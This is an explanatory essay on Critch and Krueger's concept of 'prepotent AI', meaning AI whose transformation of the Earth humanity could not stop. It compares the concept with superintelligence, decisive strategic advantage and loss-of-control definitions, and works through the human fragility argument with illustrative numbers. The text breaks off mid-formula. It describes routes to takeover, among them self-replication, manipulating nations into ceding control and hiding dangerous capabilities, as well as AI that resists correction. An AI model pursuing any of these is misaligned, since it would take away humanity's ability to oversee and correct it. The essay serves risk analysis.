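# Prepotent AI: transformative AI that humanity could not stop, as a threshold for existential risk

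## The earlier concepts: superintelligence, transformative AI and decisive strategic advantage

Prepotent AI is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and which no group of people living at the time could stop or reverse. Andrew Critch and David Krueger introduced the term in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) to identify the AI technologies that could threaten human survival. Other writers had already proposed concepts for much the same purpose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written about superintelligence and what he called a decisive strategic advantage, and Holden Karnofsky of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy about transformative AI. Critch and Krueger built on the concept of transformative AI and deliberately avoided starting from superintelligence.

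### Thresholds and existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that trial and error, which people use to manage most dangers, fails for existential risks because such a disaster leaves no opportunity to learn from the mistake. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal. A terminal disaster kills its victims or permanently cripples their prospects. An endurable disaster may be horrific, but people can recover from it; Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons.

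For risks of this kind, a threshold concept marks the last chance to act. Once the threshold is crossed, people can no longer notice an error and correct it, even if the harm is years away. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) applied this idea to career planning in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that the date to plan around is the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it much, which might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman system.

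Any such threshold depends on who is trying to intervene and by what means. Kokotajlo's depends on what a small community of worried people could do, while Critch and Krueger's depends on what humanity could do if everyone agreed to act. Critch and Krueger's threshold is much harder to cross, so there could be a long period in which humanity is able to stop a technology but the people who want it stopped cannot persuade others to act.

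The word "existential" also needs some care, since Bostrom and ARCHES use it differently. For Bostrom, an existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is only part of this. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later divided the field into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that could feasibly be reached:

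- human extinction, before humanity reaches maturity;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets there;
- flawed realization, in which it gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair;
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there with good prospects and later loses them for good.

A stable world regime that blocked technological change forever could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

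Critch and Krueger limit their discussion to human extinction. They chose this focus over global catastrophes more broadly for its "relative concreteness, and agreeability". Discussion of other future AI catastrophes, though "morally compelling", is highly speculative, whereas survival is a fairly definite outcome that nearly everyone thinks important. The narrower focus is sensible for a document addressed to computer scientists who may share few other political or moral views. However, it means that a permanent tyranny maintained by AI, which Bostrom would rank among the worst disasters, is not an existential risk as ARCHES uses the term.

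The ARCHES sense is also not simply a narrower version of Bostrom's, because Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. He would not necessarily call it a catastrophe if people altered themselves so much that they no longer belonged to the same biological species, and he thinks this might be very desirable. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, raises another difficulty for definitions that rest on extinction alone. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only early extinction can be the catastrophe. This objection matters little for ARCHES, which is concerned with the next hundred years.

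People seem more likely than nature to cause an extinction in that time. Critch and Krueger point out that nature has not ended the species in the past 100 centuries. If something has not happened in *n* trials, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of it happening in the next one at 1/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/102, or just under 1% for the coming century. Critch and Krueger call this use of the rule naive and treat the result as an upper limit. Bostrom reasons in the same way from a record of hundreds of thousands of years, and 200,000 years of survival would lower the estimate to about 0.05%. New technologies have no such record, so the same reasoning cannot show that their risk is low.

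### Superintelligence and transformative AI

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly every area, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it may or may not be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify. They can do things that no individual can, but Bostrom denied that they are intellects, and they do much worse than one human brain in many fields; for example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

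*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), the book that brought the subject to a wide readership, relaxed that exclusion. It included a collective form of superintelligence, which people might in principle reach by making organisations and networks work better. Both versions still define the term by a system's cognitive abilities, so any claim about the system's effects on the world needs further argument.

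Karnofsky wanted a term that started from the effect. A grantmaker has to ask how many people a development would touch and how deeply, and the largest precedents that came to mind were the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly defined transformative AI as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since this leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test, which an AI technology can pass in any of three ways:

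- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It could drive the transition directly, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

Karnofsky quoted Bostrom's 2014 definition of a superintelligence as something that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and noted that transformative AI is mostly a looser category. Anything that met Bostrom's standard would probably be transformative. But a system could also transform the world with a few abilities, such as reading the scientific literature, proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, even if it remained worse than people at many other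 tasks.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI does not require the change to be permanent. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of the term, found all of them somewhat ambiguous, and proposed that "practically irreversible" change should be at the core of the idea. By this they mean change that, by the time it has occurred, no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo. Electricity is one of their examples, because people depend on it so heavily that trying to get rid of it would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life.

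If that is right, transformative technologies are by their nature hard to undo. Unstoppable AI is still a separate concept, because people may be able to stop a technology even when doing so would be very harmful. Humanity could shut down its power stations tomorrow if everyone agreed to it, but has overwhelming reasons not to. Critch and Krueger are interested in technologies for which even unanimous agreement would come too late. They use "transformative AI" in roughly Karnofsky's looser sense, which allows for systems that people can still stop, and they treat prepotent AI as a subset of transformative AI.

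### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom's book also contains the concept closest to prepotence. He asked whether one AI project might get so far ahead of its rivals that it gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority in technology and other respects "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The advantage might belong to a project under human control or to the AI system itself. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* observes that the advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that would have let its owner take over the world in the year 1000 might be of little use for that today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, because it might require being safe from attack, both now and later, which destruction does not.

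In Bostrom's analysis, whether anyone would gain such an advantage depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to strong superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. To gauge likely leads, Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, satellite launches and human spaceflight. The second country trailed the first by between about one month and about 60 months, which is longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

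The cases in between are less obvious. Bostrom gives an example in which a six-month lead becomes overwhelming even though each takeoff lasts a year and the two projects overlap. Each project takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover point, after which the system's own contribution to its improvement sets off a strong feedback loop, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover point.

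The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on the assumed burst of growth after month nine. Bostrom conceded that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve a human-level system further, and that a slow takeoff could not be excluded. He also described how followers can reduce any leader's advantage by copying. This might affect an AI system less than a human organisation, because an AI system has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe.

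A project with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to suppress its competitors and form a singleton. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten. Even a moral code could qualify, if it spread everywhere and its followers enforced it well enough to coordinate the whole world. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. But if a singleton goes bad, there is no neighbouring society to overtake it, take in its refugees or serve as a better model. Bostrom thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever.

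An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may not use it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and may have had, or been able to achieve, a decisive military advantage. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened a first strike against any country that tried to develop a bomb, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others advocated at the time. Or it could have bargained for a United Nations with no vetoes and a nuclear monopoly. It did neither, the Soviet Union tested a bomb, and the world stayed multipolar, with several powerful actors and none dominating the rest. Bostrom devoted a chapter to multipolar outcomes after the arrival of advanced AI, including how a singleton might still form later, for example by treaty.

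### The origin and aims of ARCHES

Critch and Krueger published ARCHES in June 2020, when Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They wrote mainly for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject and wanted to see what technical problems it might raise. They state that persuading sceptics that extinction is likely is not their main goal. Most of the document examines 29 research directions, describing how each might help humanity survive and what harm it might do as a side effect. On the accompanying web page, Critch says the report's two aims are to show the many ways in which AI research bears on human survival and to introduce the concept of prepotence.

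Critch and Krueger quote two earlier writers who shared the worry behind that concept. In 1951 the computer scientist Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage "take control". The mathematician Norbert Wiener came closer to the idea of a threshold in 1960. He warned that if people start a machine that acts too fast and irrevocably for them to interfere, they had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

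Superintelligence would have been the natural place to begin, since Bostrom's book was by then the standard treatment, but Critch and Krueger had two reasons for beginning elsewhere. The first concerns Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable. He supported it with claims such as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones, including preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Critch and Krueger observe that this reasoning seems to assume an AI that behaves approximately as a rational agent, with goals that it plans to achieve. They call the assumption unnecessary. An advanced AI may well be such an agent, but a concept that depends on the assumption would not help with a dangerous technology that had no unified goals, or with many separate systems whose combined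 effect did the damage.

The second reason is that a system might need far fewer abilities to be dangerous than the definition of superintelligence requires. It could have little general wisdom and still copy itself faster than anyone could respond. Critch and Krueger therefore look for "minimum viable existential risks", specific sets of capabilities that would be enough on their own to pose an existential risk. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a review of 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, likewise warns that terms based on the form of a future system, such as superintelligence, can divert attention from dangerous capabilities in systems that are not fully general.

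Critch calls prepotence a weaker property than human-level AI or superintelligence, which is fair as a claim about the abilities required. But prepotence may be harder to detect. Researchers can compare a system's performance with that of people before releasing it, but whether humanity could stop the system afterwards also depends on humanity's defences. Critch and Krueger list failure to recognise prepotence before deployment as one way a catastrophe could begin.

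## The definition of prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent, relative to humanity, if its deployment would transform humanity's habitat in a way that is both "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity". The habitat is currently the Earth, though the wording allows for people to live elsewhere one day. "Prepotent" is an existing English word meaning very powerful or predominant. Its counterparts in several Romance languages can also mean arrogant or despotic, which is more specific than Critch and Krueger intend.

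An AI can be prepotent while it is still in a laboratory, because the definition concerns what would happen if someone deployed it. The change it would cause also doesn't have to be harmful. An AI that nobody could stop from rebuilding the world economy around cheap clean energy might qualify even if almost everyone welcomed the result.

### What counts as an AI system

ARCHES defines an "AI system" as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units. The units may cooperate or compete, and so may the people who built them. Critch and Krueger want the term to cover tools, agents, multi-agent systems and "societies of machines". A group of systems can therefore be prepotent even if people could easily switch off any one of them.

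Prepotence can also arise from the work of groups that never planned it. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, Group A deploys a powerful system that manages machine learning development online. The system is not prepotent because it lacks some key cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm that provides this ability, and Group A's system finds and uses it. Neither group alone is responsible for the prepotent system that results. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that each keep emitting carbon for local economic reasons, and they warn that the world could accumulate "AI pollution", meaning public algorithms and hardware that are dangerous in combination.

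Such a broad definition makes it harder to decide what counts as one system. Suppose a self-copying program would be unstoppable on its own, but someone deploys a defensive system alongside it that keeps it in check. The program is prepotent by itself, but the two systems together are not. Critch and Krueger note that it can be useful to view the same machines either as one composite system or as several, but here that choice determines whether they count as prepotent. The simplest policy is to assess the collection whose deployment is in question and treat everything else, including other AI systems, as part of its environment.

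### At least as impactful as humanity

To meet the first condition, a system's effects must be at least as significant as humanity's whole transformation of the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Critch and Krueger say this roughly corresponds to Karnofsky's transformative AI, so they describe prepotent AI as transformative AI that humanity cannot stop after deployment.

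The correspondence is very rough. Karnofsky requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, whereas the ARCHES condition covers both revolutions and everything else people have done to the planet. An unstoppable AI whose effects matched only the industrial revolution would be prepotent under the short description but not under the condition as written. The looser reading seems closer to the purpose of the concept, since such an AI would be alarming enough.

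Critch and Krueger do not say how to measure impact. The word "habitat" suggests physical quantities, such as the area of land converted or the amount of carbon moved, but the two revolutions also changed how people lived and worked. An AI that replaced every government but left the landscape alone would have an enormous impact by a political measure and almost none by a physical one.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, faced a similar difficulty when they compared published scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They used economic loss as a stand-in for severity and scored it on a logarithmic scale from 0, for a loss of $1, to 100, for a loss of $550 trillion. A loss of $1.4 billion, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks, scores about 62. This allows people to rank scenarios, but it measures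 only harm, while the ARCHES condition includes change of every kind, and there is no agreed dollar value for what humanity has done to the Earth. The lack of a measure matters mainly for AI whose effects would be smaller than replacing the world's economy.

### Unstoppable to humanity

A system meets the second condition if no "concurrently existing collective of humans" could stop or reverse its transformative impact, "even if every human in the collective were suddenly in unanimous agreement" to do so.

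To be prepotent, an AI must have an impact that people cannot stop, whether or not they can stop the AI itself. An AI meets this condition if the changes it set off would continue even after people destroyed every computer it runs on. If people can repair its effects as fast as it produces them, it does not meet the condition, even if they cannot destroy the program.

An AI system is not prepotent if humanity could either stop or reverse the transformation it causes. A system can therefore do permanent damage without being prepotent, as long as people could stop the transformation partway.

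The collective can be any group, up to the whole of humanity. If everyone agreed, humanity could do anything a smaller group could do, since the rest could let that group act. The condition therefore depends on what all living people could achieve together.

The test assumes that people suddenly agree, so political disagreement alone cannot make an AI prepotent. If two governments each hold one of the keys needed to shut an AI down, and neither will turn its key, the AI is not prepotent. The test does not assume that people also gain any knowledge, equipment or time they would otherwise lack.

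Critch and Krueger add that "merely altering the nature of the transformative impact" does not count as stopping it. Suppose machines are covering the land with factories, and people can persuade them to spare one region or build underground. People have then influenced the transformation, but it continues. Without this rule, almost any AI that responded to requests would fall outside the definition, however little the requests achieved. The boundary is still blurred, because a large enough alteration, such as getting the machines to do all their building on Mars, would stop the transformation of the Earth.

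### A semi-formal restatement and what it leaves open

The definition can be put in symbols, although the notation here is a gloss and does not come from ARCHES. Let *S* be an AI system and *t* a time at which it is, or would be, in use. Let *I*(*S*, *t*) be the size of the change to the Earth that would result, and *M*(*t*) the size of the change that humanity has made up to *t*. For any group *G* of people alive at *t*, let *A*(*G*, *t*) be the set of things that *G* could do if all its members agreed. Then *S* is prepotent at *t* if both of these hold:

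1. *I*(*S*, *t*) ≥ *M*(*t*);
2. for every group *G*, no action in *A*(*G*, *t*) stops or reverses the change.

The second condition fails if one group has one effective action. Whether it holds therefore depends heavily on which actions belong in *A*(*G*, *t*), a question Critch and Krueger leave open.

It is unclear whether humanity's ability to stop an AI includes using other AI systems. People can do very little to a computer network without tools, so their abilities must include some tools, and an obedient defensive AI seems to be another tool. If it counts, the same program could be prepotent in a poorly defended world but not in a well defended one. A defensive AI that would act regardless of what people wanted is a less clear case, because it would stop the dangerous transformation even though no group of humans had the ability to stop it.

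The definition also sets no deadline for stopping the system. People might be able to shut a system down only after 30 years of work, when it needs just two years to finish transforming the Earth. The phrase "concurrently existing" suggests that people alive at the time must have the ability, which sets a limit of roughly one lifetime, but that is still too long for a fast system. The two conditions fit together best if people must be able either to stop the change before it reaches the scale in the first condition or to reverse it afterwards.

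Read literally, the definition counts an AI as stoppable no matter how much harm stopping it would cause. An AI that people could halt only by shutting down every electricity grid for a year would be stoppable, even though the shutdown might kill billions of people.

It is also unclear whether people count as able to stop an AI if its shutdown command exists but nobody knows it. In one sense they could, because someone might type the right characters by luck. In the ordinary sense they could not, just as a person who does not know the combination cannot open a safe. The ordinary sense seems better here, since the concept is meant to identify when humanity has really lost the power to intervene.

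### How a system could become prepotent

Critch and Krueger think that prepotent AI is probably physically possible. Human beings are the product of random evolution and natural selection, and there is no obvious reason why nothing could surpass their ability to control their physical environment. They name three abilities that might make an AI prepotent, without claiming that the list is complete:

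- technological autonomy, the ability to outperform the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals combined at original research and engineering;
- replication speed, the ability to copy itself and consume the Earth's resources too quickly for civilisation to intervene;
- social acumen, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, whether suddenly or gradually.

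An AI could also become prepotent without gaining any ability if humanity grew weaker. Critch and Krueger describe this possibility for AI that humans cannot survive. In their scenario, people deploy a technology, and then a war or some other conflict destroys resources or coordination. The systems that use the technology do not adjust their behaviour, which becomes lethal because humanity is more vulnerable. The same reasoning applies to prepotence, since anything that removes actions from *A*(*G*, *t*) makes the second condition easier to meet.

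However, only some losses of coordination can make an AI prepotent. Hostility between nations cannot do so by itself, because the definition already supposes that everyone agrees. An AI could become prepotent if communication networks were destroyed, or if the engineers who knew how to run things without it died.

The decline might also be slow. Critch and Krueger list "human enfeeblement" among the social conditions that make a catastrophe more likely. If machines take over most work, people may become physically and mentally weaker, and may then mismanage the hazardous technologies that earlier generations left them. Critch and Krueger recommend monitoring traits such as literacy, numeracy, attention span and working memory to detect a widespread decline. They present enfeeblement mainly as a source of mistakes, but under their definition it could also make a system prepotent without any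 change to the system itself, because a less capable humanity might no longer be able to stop it.

### Unsurvivable AI and extinctive AI

AI alignment is the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves in accordance with the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. It is hard to say what alignment with all of humanity would mean, given how much people disagree. Critch and Krueger avoid this difficulty by using human survival as the criterion. They define a misaligned prepotent AI (MPAI), which they also call unsurvivable AI, as one whose deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive.

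This is a very low standard of alignment. A prepotent AI that kept a few thousand people alive in captivity would meet it. Critch and Krueger accept that discussions less focused on survival might need a different threshold. They also leave open what it means for a system to "bring about" conditions. If System A builds System B, and System B makes the Earth uninhabitable, it is unclear whether System A has also brought about those conditions.

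Critch and Krueger treat MPAI and unsurvivable AI as the same category because they hold that any unsurvivable system is automatically prepotent. They do not argue for this at length. If an AI designed a pathogen, released it in many cities at once and deleted itself, and the disease killed everyone, the AI would clearly be unsurvivable. But it would have ruled nothing and would no longer exist, so it is not obvious that it was prepotent.

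The AI still meets the second condition, because that condition concerns its impact, and nobody could stop the disease. If a vaccine could have saved enough people for the species to survive, the AI would have been survivable. In general, people who can stop a lethal change in time can survive it. The exception is an AI whose transformation could be stopped only by something that would itself kill everyone. If a transformation counts as stoppable however much harm stopping it would do, that AI would be both stoppable and unsurvivable, which contradicts the claim that unsurvivable AI is unstoppable.

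The example fits the first condition less easily. A year after the epidemic, most of the Earth would look much as people had left it. The AI would have converted far less land and moved far less material than ten thousand years of farming and industry. One could reply that humanity's disappearance would slowly undo much of what humanity had done, a change of similar size in the opposite direction. One could also measure significance by what matters to people, in which case extinction outweighs everything else. The example meets the condition under either reply, but both require a generous reading of "impactful". It would be simpler to stipulate that human extinction always meets the first condition.

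Critch and Krueger distinguish unsurvivable AI from what they call extinctive AI, which includes systems that would lead to human extinction even though people could prevent it at every point. Humanity might die out while its habitat remained livable, if the extinction were somehow willful. For example, people might stop having children because AI systems provide such absorbing company. Critch and Krueger say that this may be very important, but they do not pursue it. They suspect that prepotent AI may be unsurvivable by default, since most possible states of the Earth would kill humans. Categories between the two would then be of little use.

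Critch and Krueger place extinctive AI between unsurvivable and prepotent AI: all unsurvivable AI is extinctive, all extinctive AI is prepotent, and all prepotent AI is transformative. The second of these claims holds only for some extinctive systems. People must be unable to stop the transformation but able to prevent their own extinction, for example by steering the change in a safer direction. If people could switch off the absorbing companions but failed to do so for generations, the AI would be extinctive but not prepotent, contrary to Critch and Krueger's classification.

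### Deployment events

A technology may already be prepotent when someone deploys it, or become prepotent while in use. Critch and Krueger call either case a prepotent AI deployment event, because humanity's loss of control may be much the same in both. They define deployment events for transformative AI and MPAI in the same way.

| Deployment event | What has become true | What people may still be able to do |
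|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | A very large global transformation is on its way | Stop or reverse it |
| Prepotent AI | Nobody can stop or reverse the transformation | Channel or direct it |
| MPAI | Nobody can prevent human extinction | Nothing that would save the species, although extinction may be some time off |

Every MPAI is prepotent and every prepotent AI is transformative, so the first deployed MPAI cannot come before the first deployed prepotent AI, which cannot come before the first deployed transformative AI. In symbols, *T*<sub>trans</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>prep</sub> ≤ *T*<sub>MPAI</sub>. Two or all three of the times may coincide. If a company released an already unsurvivable system before any transformative AI was in use, all three events would occur at once. In a slower sequence, an AI might transform industry for ten years while people could still withdraw it, and only then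 become impossible to stop.

The interval between the second event and the third is harder to interpret, because an MPAI is a system whose deployment *would* make the Earth unsurvivable. A prepotent AI that will eventually do that could count as an MPAI from the start, which would leave no interval. The interval makes sense if the outcome is still undecided when people lose the ability to stop the AI. They can no longer end the transformation, but they can steer it towards a survivable result until the MPAI event, when they lose that ability too.

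Developers could miss either form of prepotent AI deployment event. If a system becomes prepotent after release, they may lack information about how it now interacts with the world, ignore that information, or fail to draw the right conclusion from it. If it is prepotent before release, they may not have assessed it for this property, or may have got the assessment wrong. Critch and Krueger add that a selection process could favour systems whose behaviour hides dangerous capabilities, whether or not the systems can meaningfully be said to intend deception.

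### How readers received the term

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) announced ARCHES on its website in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)"* (2020), describing prepotence as likely to occur before superintelligence and enough to pose a "substantial (arguably inevitable) existential threat". Critch and Krueger are more cautious in ARCHES itself, where they decline to estimate how likely a prepotent AI would be to cause extinction if people made a serious effort to prevent it.

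The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, interviewed Critch about ARCHES on its podcast. The interview lasted more than an hour and three quarters, with about six minutes on prepotent AI and slightly less on MPAI. An October 2020 blog post, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, responded enthusiastically to the interview and recommended prepotence as a potentially more useful property than superintelligence for thinking about existential risk. It quotes Critch distinguishing control from alignment by imagining a powerful system "looking after you, but not letting you control it". In the terms of ARCHES, such a system could be prepotent without being unsurvivable.

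The same post raises the question of whether a superintelligence that is not prepotent is a meaningful idea. It is under the two definitions, because superintelligence is defined by a system's intellectual abilities and prepotence by what would happen to the Earth after the system's deployment. Neither property logically implies the other. A superintelligence with few resources, whose operators could still switch it off, would not be prepotent. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that such a situation would last, but they are not part of his definition of superintelligence.

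A commenter on a July 2020 link post on the forum LessWrong, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, singled out the ARCHES passage on AI pollution. Another reader wanted to see an argument that prepotent AI is more dangerous than AI that people can stop, and suggested that a treaty to make prepotent AI impossible everywhere would amount to a prepotent agency. Under the ARCHES definition, this is true only if an AI system enforces the treaty and humanity could not repeal it even by unanimous agreement, so an ordinary treaty with human inspectors would not qualify.

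The term does not seem to have spread much beyond the readers of ARCHES. Most later work uses "loss of control". Stix and colleagues quote seven definitions of that phrase, from sources that include a US Senate bill, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the *International AI Safety Report*, and none of them contains the word "prepotent". The word's unfamiliarity probably limited its spread. "Loss of control" is easier to understand on first hearing, although the seven definitions differ on whether people could ever regain control and on how capable the AI must be.

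### Later definitions

A 2022 definition of "uncontrollable AI" has a condition much like the second one in ARCHES. It calls an AI uncontrollable if it can circumvent or counter nearly all human measures to correct its decisions or restrict its influence on the world. As with prepotence, the AI need not be superintelligent and needs only the particular skills to overcome human efforts to control it.

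The definition of uncontrollable AI assumes that the AI has a goal and plans how to reach it, an assumption Critch and Krueger wanted to avoid. It also requires no minimum impact, so a program that hid on the internet, evaded every attempt to remove it and did nothing important would be uncontrollable but not prepotent. An AI that released a pathogen and then deleted itself might be prepotent without meeting that definition of uncontrollable, because it never had to resist correction.

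Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an economic estimate. They then proposed three categories. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" does great harm and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. "Strict loss of control" causes maximum damage that nobody can contain, notably human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

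Strict loss of control requires a catastrophe, so it is closer to MPAI than to prepotence. A prepotent AI that left people safe and comfortable would not qualify. The bounded category gives a separate name to AI that humanity could halt only by accepting terrible losses. ARCHES counts such AI as stoppable. Stix and colleagues also separate two difficulties that the ARCHES definition combines: preventing the AI from taking further harmful actions, and interrupting the harmful process it has already begun, which they compare to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall. In the pathogen example, only the second difficulty remains.

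They warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can identify the moment control is lost, especially in advance. This complicates the ARCHES timeline. A prepotent AI deployment event has a definite time in principle, but if humanity's ability to stop a system declines gradually, and depends on how much time and sacrifice one allows for stopping it, people may disagree about the date by decades.

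*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and denies that control is all or nothing. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably, and argues that control always depends on who has it and at what level. One group may lose control while another keeps it, and a group that loses control of details may keep control of what matters most to it. The paper also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. Critch and Krueger's broad notion of an AI system allows for the same possibility. But their definition considers only humanity as a whole and sets one very demanding level, at which nobody can stop a transformation of the whole Earth. A particular country, profession or generation could therefore lose control of its own future without any AI counting as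 prepotent, as long as humanity as a whole could still intervene.

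## Why an unstoppable AI might be unsurvivable

The definition of prepotent AI does not include harm, so the claim that such an AI would probably kill everyone needs a separate argument. Critch and Krueger offer what they call the human fragility argument, which is mainly about side effects. The AI could kill everyone without being hostile to people, or having goals of any kind, if it changed the Earth without regard to what people need to stay alive.

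### The human fragility argument

Step by step, the argument is:

1. Humans can survive only within narrow physical limits, whereas machines can operate in a much wider range of environments.
2. Most possible future states of the Earth lie outside the limits for humans.
3. A prepotent AI would change the whole Earth, and people could not stop or reverse the change.
4. If nobody makes an effort to render the AI safe for humans, nothing in particular keeps the change within human limits.
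5. Deploying a prepotent AI without such an effort would therefore probably make the Earth unsurvivable.

People need oxygen, liquid water and complex digestible food. They also need air pressure, temperature and radiation to stay within certain ranges, and air and water free of many toxic compounds. A large enough change in any one of these would be fatal. Machines already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only if machines maintain safe conditions around them. An AI could therefore make conditions on Earth fatal to people without damaging its own equipment or slowing itself down.

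Critch and Krueger accept that any particular route to extinction is unlikely, but argue that there are many routes and one is enough. They also expect changes to build up, so an AI might leave the Earth habitable at first and make it uninhabitable after many years of the same activity.

Critch compares humanity's safety to a car's in a podcast interview quoted in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*. A car is safe while it stays on the road and does not overheat, and humanity is safe while it can "stay in the region of state space where humans exist", where state space is the set of all conditions a system could be in. The fragility argument holds that this region is small and that an AI built without attention to its boundary will probably cross it.

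Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent AI to an arbitrarily generated planet. People could not live unprotected on any other planet in the solar system, so a planet picked at random would almost certainly kill them. But an AI would start from the present Earth, which is habitable and might remain so after a moderate random change. Humanity's own transformation of the Earth is the only known one as large as the definition requires, and the human population grew enormously during it. The comparison is therefore more convincing for an AI whose effects go far beyond humanity's or keep growing indefinitely.

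Other species can no more stop human industry than people could stop a prepotent AI. Humans have driven many species to extinction, often unintentionally, but most have survived so far, and a few, such as rats and chickens, have multiplied. This suggests that living alongside something indifferent and much more powerful is very dangerous but not certain to be fatal. The comparison may understate the danger, because more species may still die out and because humans need much the same air, water and temperatures as other animals, while a machine economy would not.

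### An illustrative calculation

Suppose human survival depends on 20 conditions and a prepotent AI has a 5% chance of breaking each one. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from ARCHES. If the risks are independent, the probability that all 20 conditions hold is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. Humanity would have about a 64% chance of dying out, even though no single risk was above 5%.

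The result depends heavily on the risks to each condition being independent. If a single cause would break either all of the conditions or none, the chance of survival rises to 95%. Or suppose the AI is equally likely to be gentle, with a 1% chance of breaking each condition, or harsh, with a 9% chance. The average risk to each condition is still 5%, but the chance of survival is (0.99<sup>20</sup> + 0.91<sup>20</sup>)/2, or about 48%. Some correlation seems likely, because industrial activity that overheated the planet would probably also ruin farmland and pollute water.

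In principle, dependence between the conditions could instead lower the chance of survival. If the AI were certain to break exactly one of the 20 conditions, and each was equally likely to be the one, the risk to each would still be 5% but nobody would survive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that it is wrong in general to multiply the probabilities of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human influence, because these outcomes may not be independent.

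Designers could also protect the conditions. If they reduced each independent risk from 5% to 0.5%, humanity's chance of survival would be about 90%. To reach 99%, they would have to reduce each risk to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A single oversight could undo this work. If the designers made 19 conditions perfectly safe but the AI was certain to break the twentieth, everyone would die.

The protection would also have to last. If each condition faced a 0.5% risk every century, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving ten centuries. Critch and Krueger note that people would need to ensure "permanently" that the AI stayed within the limits.

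### Real systems are not random draws

The weakest step in the argument is the one from "most possible states" to "probably", because counting the possible states of the Earth is little help in predicting which one would follow. Most houses stand, even though most ways of piling up bricks and timber would not produce a house that does, because builders do not pile up materials at random. Likewise, developers choose what to train an AI to do, customers choose which products to buy, and governments can prohibit some products.

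Critch and Krueger concede this point. They say that the danger depends on the distribution from which the prepotent AI comes, and that this distribution depends in turn on how much effort humanity puts into safety. One can write the probability of extinction, given that someone deploys a prepotent AI, as

*P*(extinction) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *P*(extinction | *s*),

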